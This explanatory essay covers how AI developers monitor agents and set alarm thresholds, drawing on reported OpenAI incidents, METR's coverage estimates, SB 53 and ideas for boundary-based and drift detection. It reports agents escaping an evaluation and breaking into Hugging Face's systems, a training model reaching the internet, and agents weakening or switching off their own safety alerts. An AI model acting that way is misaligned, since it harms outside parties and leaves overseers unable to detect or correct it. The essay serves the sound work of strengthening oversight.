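In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wasn't running its misalignment monitors on that evaluation, so no alarm limit could have helped.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors running. The company reports that in the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. If responders had taken the full 30 minutes to decide, they would still have had more than 29 hours left before the breach.

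The replay is weaker evidence than it seems from those numbers. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident, when it already knew what the incident looked like, which is a bit like choosing a threshold using the test labels. Diario TI also notes that nobody has published an independent validation. A replay also doesn't test whether people would respond to the alerts in time. If such an evaluation falls under the working-hours rule, an alert on a Friday evening could wait until Monday, after the 30 hours had passed.

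The September case tested both. A model in training reached the live internet through a mistake in the setup of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, according to OpenAI, the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened their containment.

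This is better evidence than the replay, because it was a real event and a person had to respond. But it is the company's own account, and a company can report only the breaches it noticed. One success doesn't show what share of such breaches the monitors catch.

Coverage also limits how many bad sessions a monitor catches. The safety research group METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring before OpenAI expanded its monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. If bad sessions were equally common in eligible and ineligible traffic, a monitor that caught 90% of those in eligible traffic would catch between 68% and 85% of all bad sessions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that by November the company monitored all internal deployments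 that use tools.

### Protecting the alarm from the agent

In October, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened or turned off alerts from an internal monitor during two coding tasks, as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports. Neither case reached the severity level that pages security staff immediately, and nothing stopped either run automatically, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

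An alarm must therefore be protected from the system it monitors. The fuel storage standards require an alarm's sensor to be independent of whatever caused the problem. For an AI agent, the alarm limit, the list of people who get the alerts, and the program that carries out the response must also be independent, so the agent shouldn't have permission to change any of them.

The company should also treat a day without alarms as a possible fault. Suppose the document agent's monitor averages ten false alarms a day. If they occur independently, the chance of a day without any is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. Such a day would almost certainly mean something had changed, perhaps in the monitor itself, so a lower limit on daily alarms would be useful. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, which makes days without them more common, so planting a test case every day is a more reliable check.

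OpenAI plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of each category of work, and to automatically terminate any work that doesn't meet this requirement. This remedy would work like a nuclear plant's limiting condition for operation.

### Other developers and a common yardstick

OpenAI's layered design is common. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes how AI providers generally screen inputs and outputs in real time, run slower and more thorough checks on what they flag, and periodically search their logs for failures that the faster checks missed. Its sources for this include a 2026 roadmap from Google DeepMind.

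They find no standard requirements for monitoring and no shared way to sort alerts by severity. They also list open problems, including how to keep automated detection up to date as models change and how to balance its sensitivity against alert fatigue. Other high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, but AI has no widely adopted system for this. Such records would help with setting limits because they provide examples of failures in which nobody was hurt.

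Developers could compare detection times much more easily than scores, because "95% of planted incidents flagged within 15 minutes" means much the same at every company if the incidents are equally hard to detect. Each company could repeat the test after every change to its models or monitors and adjust its thresholds until it met the target again.

Anthropic took a different position from OpenAI in August, claiming that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Even if the guardrails worked well then, Anthropic would still need an alarm to find out if they stopped working. Commitments to pause can also weaken. Anthropic had earlier agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)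 reports that it softened that language in February.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the developers it covers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues explain that these include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Unlike the EU's definition of a serious incident, this definition can apply before any harm occurs. But the law doesn't define "materially" numerically, so each developer still has to decide what its monitors should treat as reportable.

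### Boundaries and slow changes

OpenAI's top-priority alerts depend on a security boundary that an agent can cross. A boundary gives the operator a known unsafe value, which an anomaly score does not. If the document agent has no reason to open the payroll folder, opening it once is enough for an alarm.

This works only if somebody has written down what the agent may do. The company could list the folders the document agent may read, the records it may change, the outside services it may contact, and who may extend the list. Without such a list, a reviewer has to infer from the agent's instructions what its user would have allowed, and two reviewers may reach different conclusions about the same session.

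No list can cover everything, and a very strict list would cause false alarms whenever a customer put a contract in an unexpected place. The company could trigger immediate alarms only when an agent crosses one of a few serious boundaries, and use scores for behavior that is just unusual.

Slow changes can escape both. Suppose the document agent starts to guess missing invoice dates instead of asking staff, at first on 0.5% of invoices, and the share grows by a tenth each month. After two years it would be guessing on almost 5%. It would never have opened a forbidden folder, and a reviewer who read any single transcript would see a small, plausible decision. Sidhu and colleagues cite a similar concern about harms that look insignificant one at a time but become severe in total.

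To detect this, the company needs to count the guesses and compare the count with a fixed baseline, for instance using a CUSUM. It also needs to keep the original list of permissions. An agent that could read two folders at launch may now be able to read 15, send email and issue refunds. Even if every extension was properly approved, the alarm limits from launch were set for a much less powerful agent.
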